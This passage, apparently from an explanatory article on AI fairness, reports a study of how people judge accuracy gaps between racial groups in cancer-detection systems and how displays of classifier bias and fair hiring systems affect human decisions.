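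People may also see a gap between groups and consider it fair. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people, most of whom had some knowledge of machine learning, to rate imaginary systems for detecting cancer. In one example, a model trained only on patients of race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on patients of race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined systems: one with 88% accuracy for both groups, one with 83% for both, and one with 88% for race A and 78% for race B.

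When the separate models differed in this way, participants rated the system that kept the gap highest on average. Its lead over the system with 83% for both was statistically significant, but its lead over the one with 88% for both was less certain. When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, participants preferred equal accuracy. They seem to have taken the separate models' accuracy as a sign of how hard the task was for each group. If the group with the higher accuracy also had more training data, the preference for keeping the gap was no longer significant, presumably because the gap might then come from poor data collection.

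Someone who learns that a classifier misses more female surgeons could therefore conclude that women's biographies are simply harder to classify. To prevent this, a display would have to show where the gap comes from, for example that women made up only 14.8% of the surgeons in the training data. Nobody seems to have tested highlighted text with both associations and error rates beside it.

Changing the model may help more than changing the display. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the European hiring and lending experiment with 1,411 professionals. The EU Policy Lab reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the professionals' decisions but did not eliminate it. An employer who rents a classifier from another company often can't retrain it, and Goyal and colleagues see disclosure as most useful in such cases.
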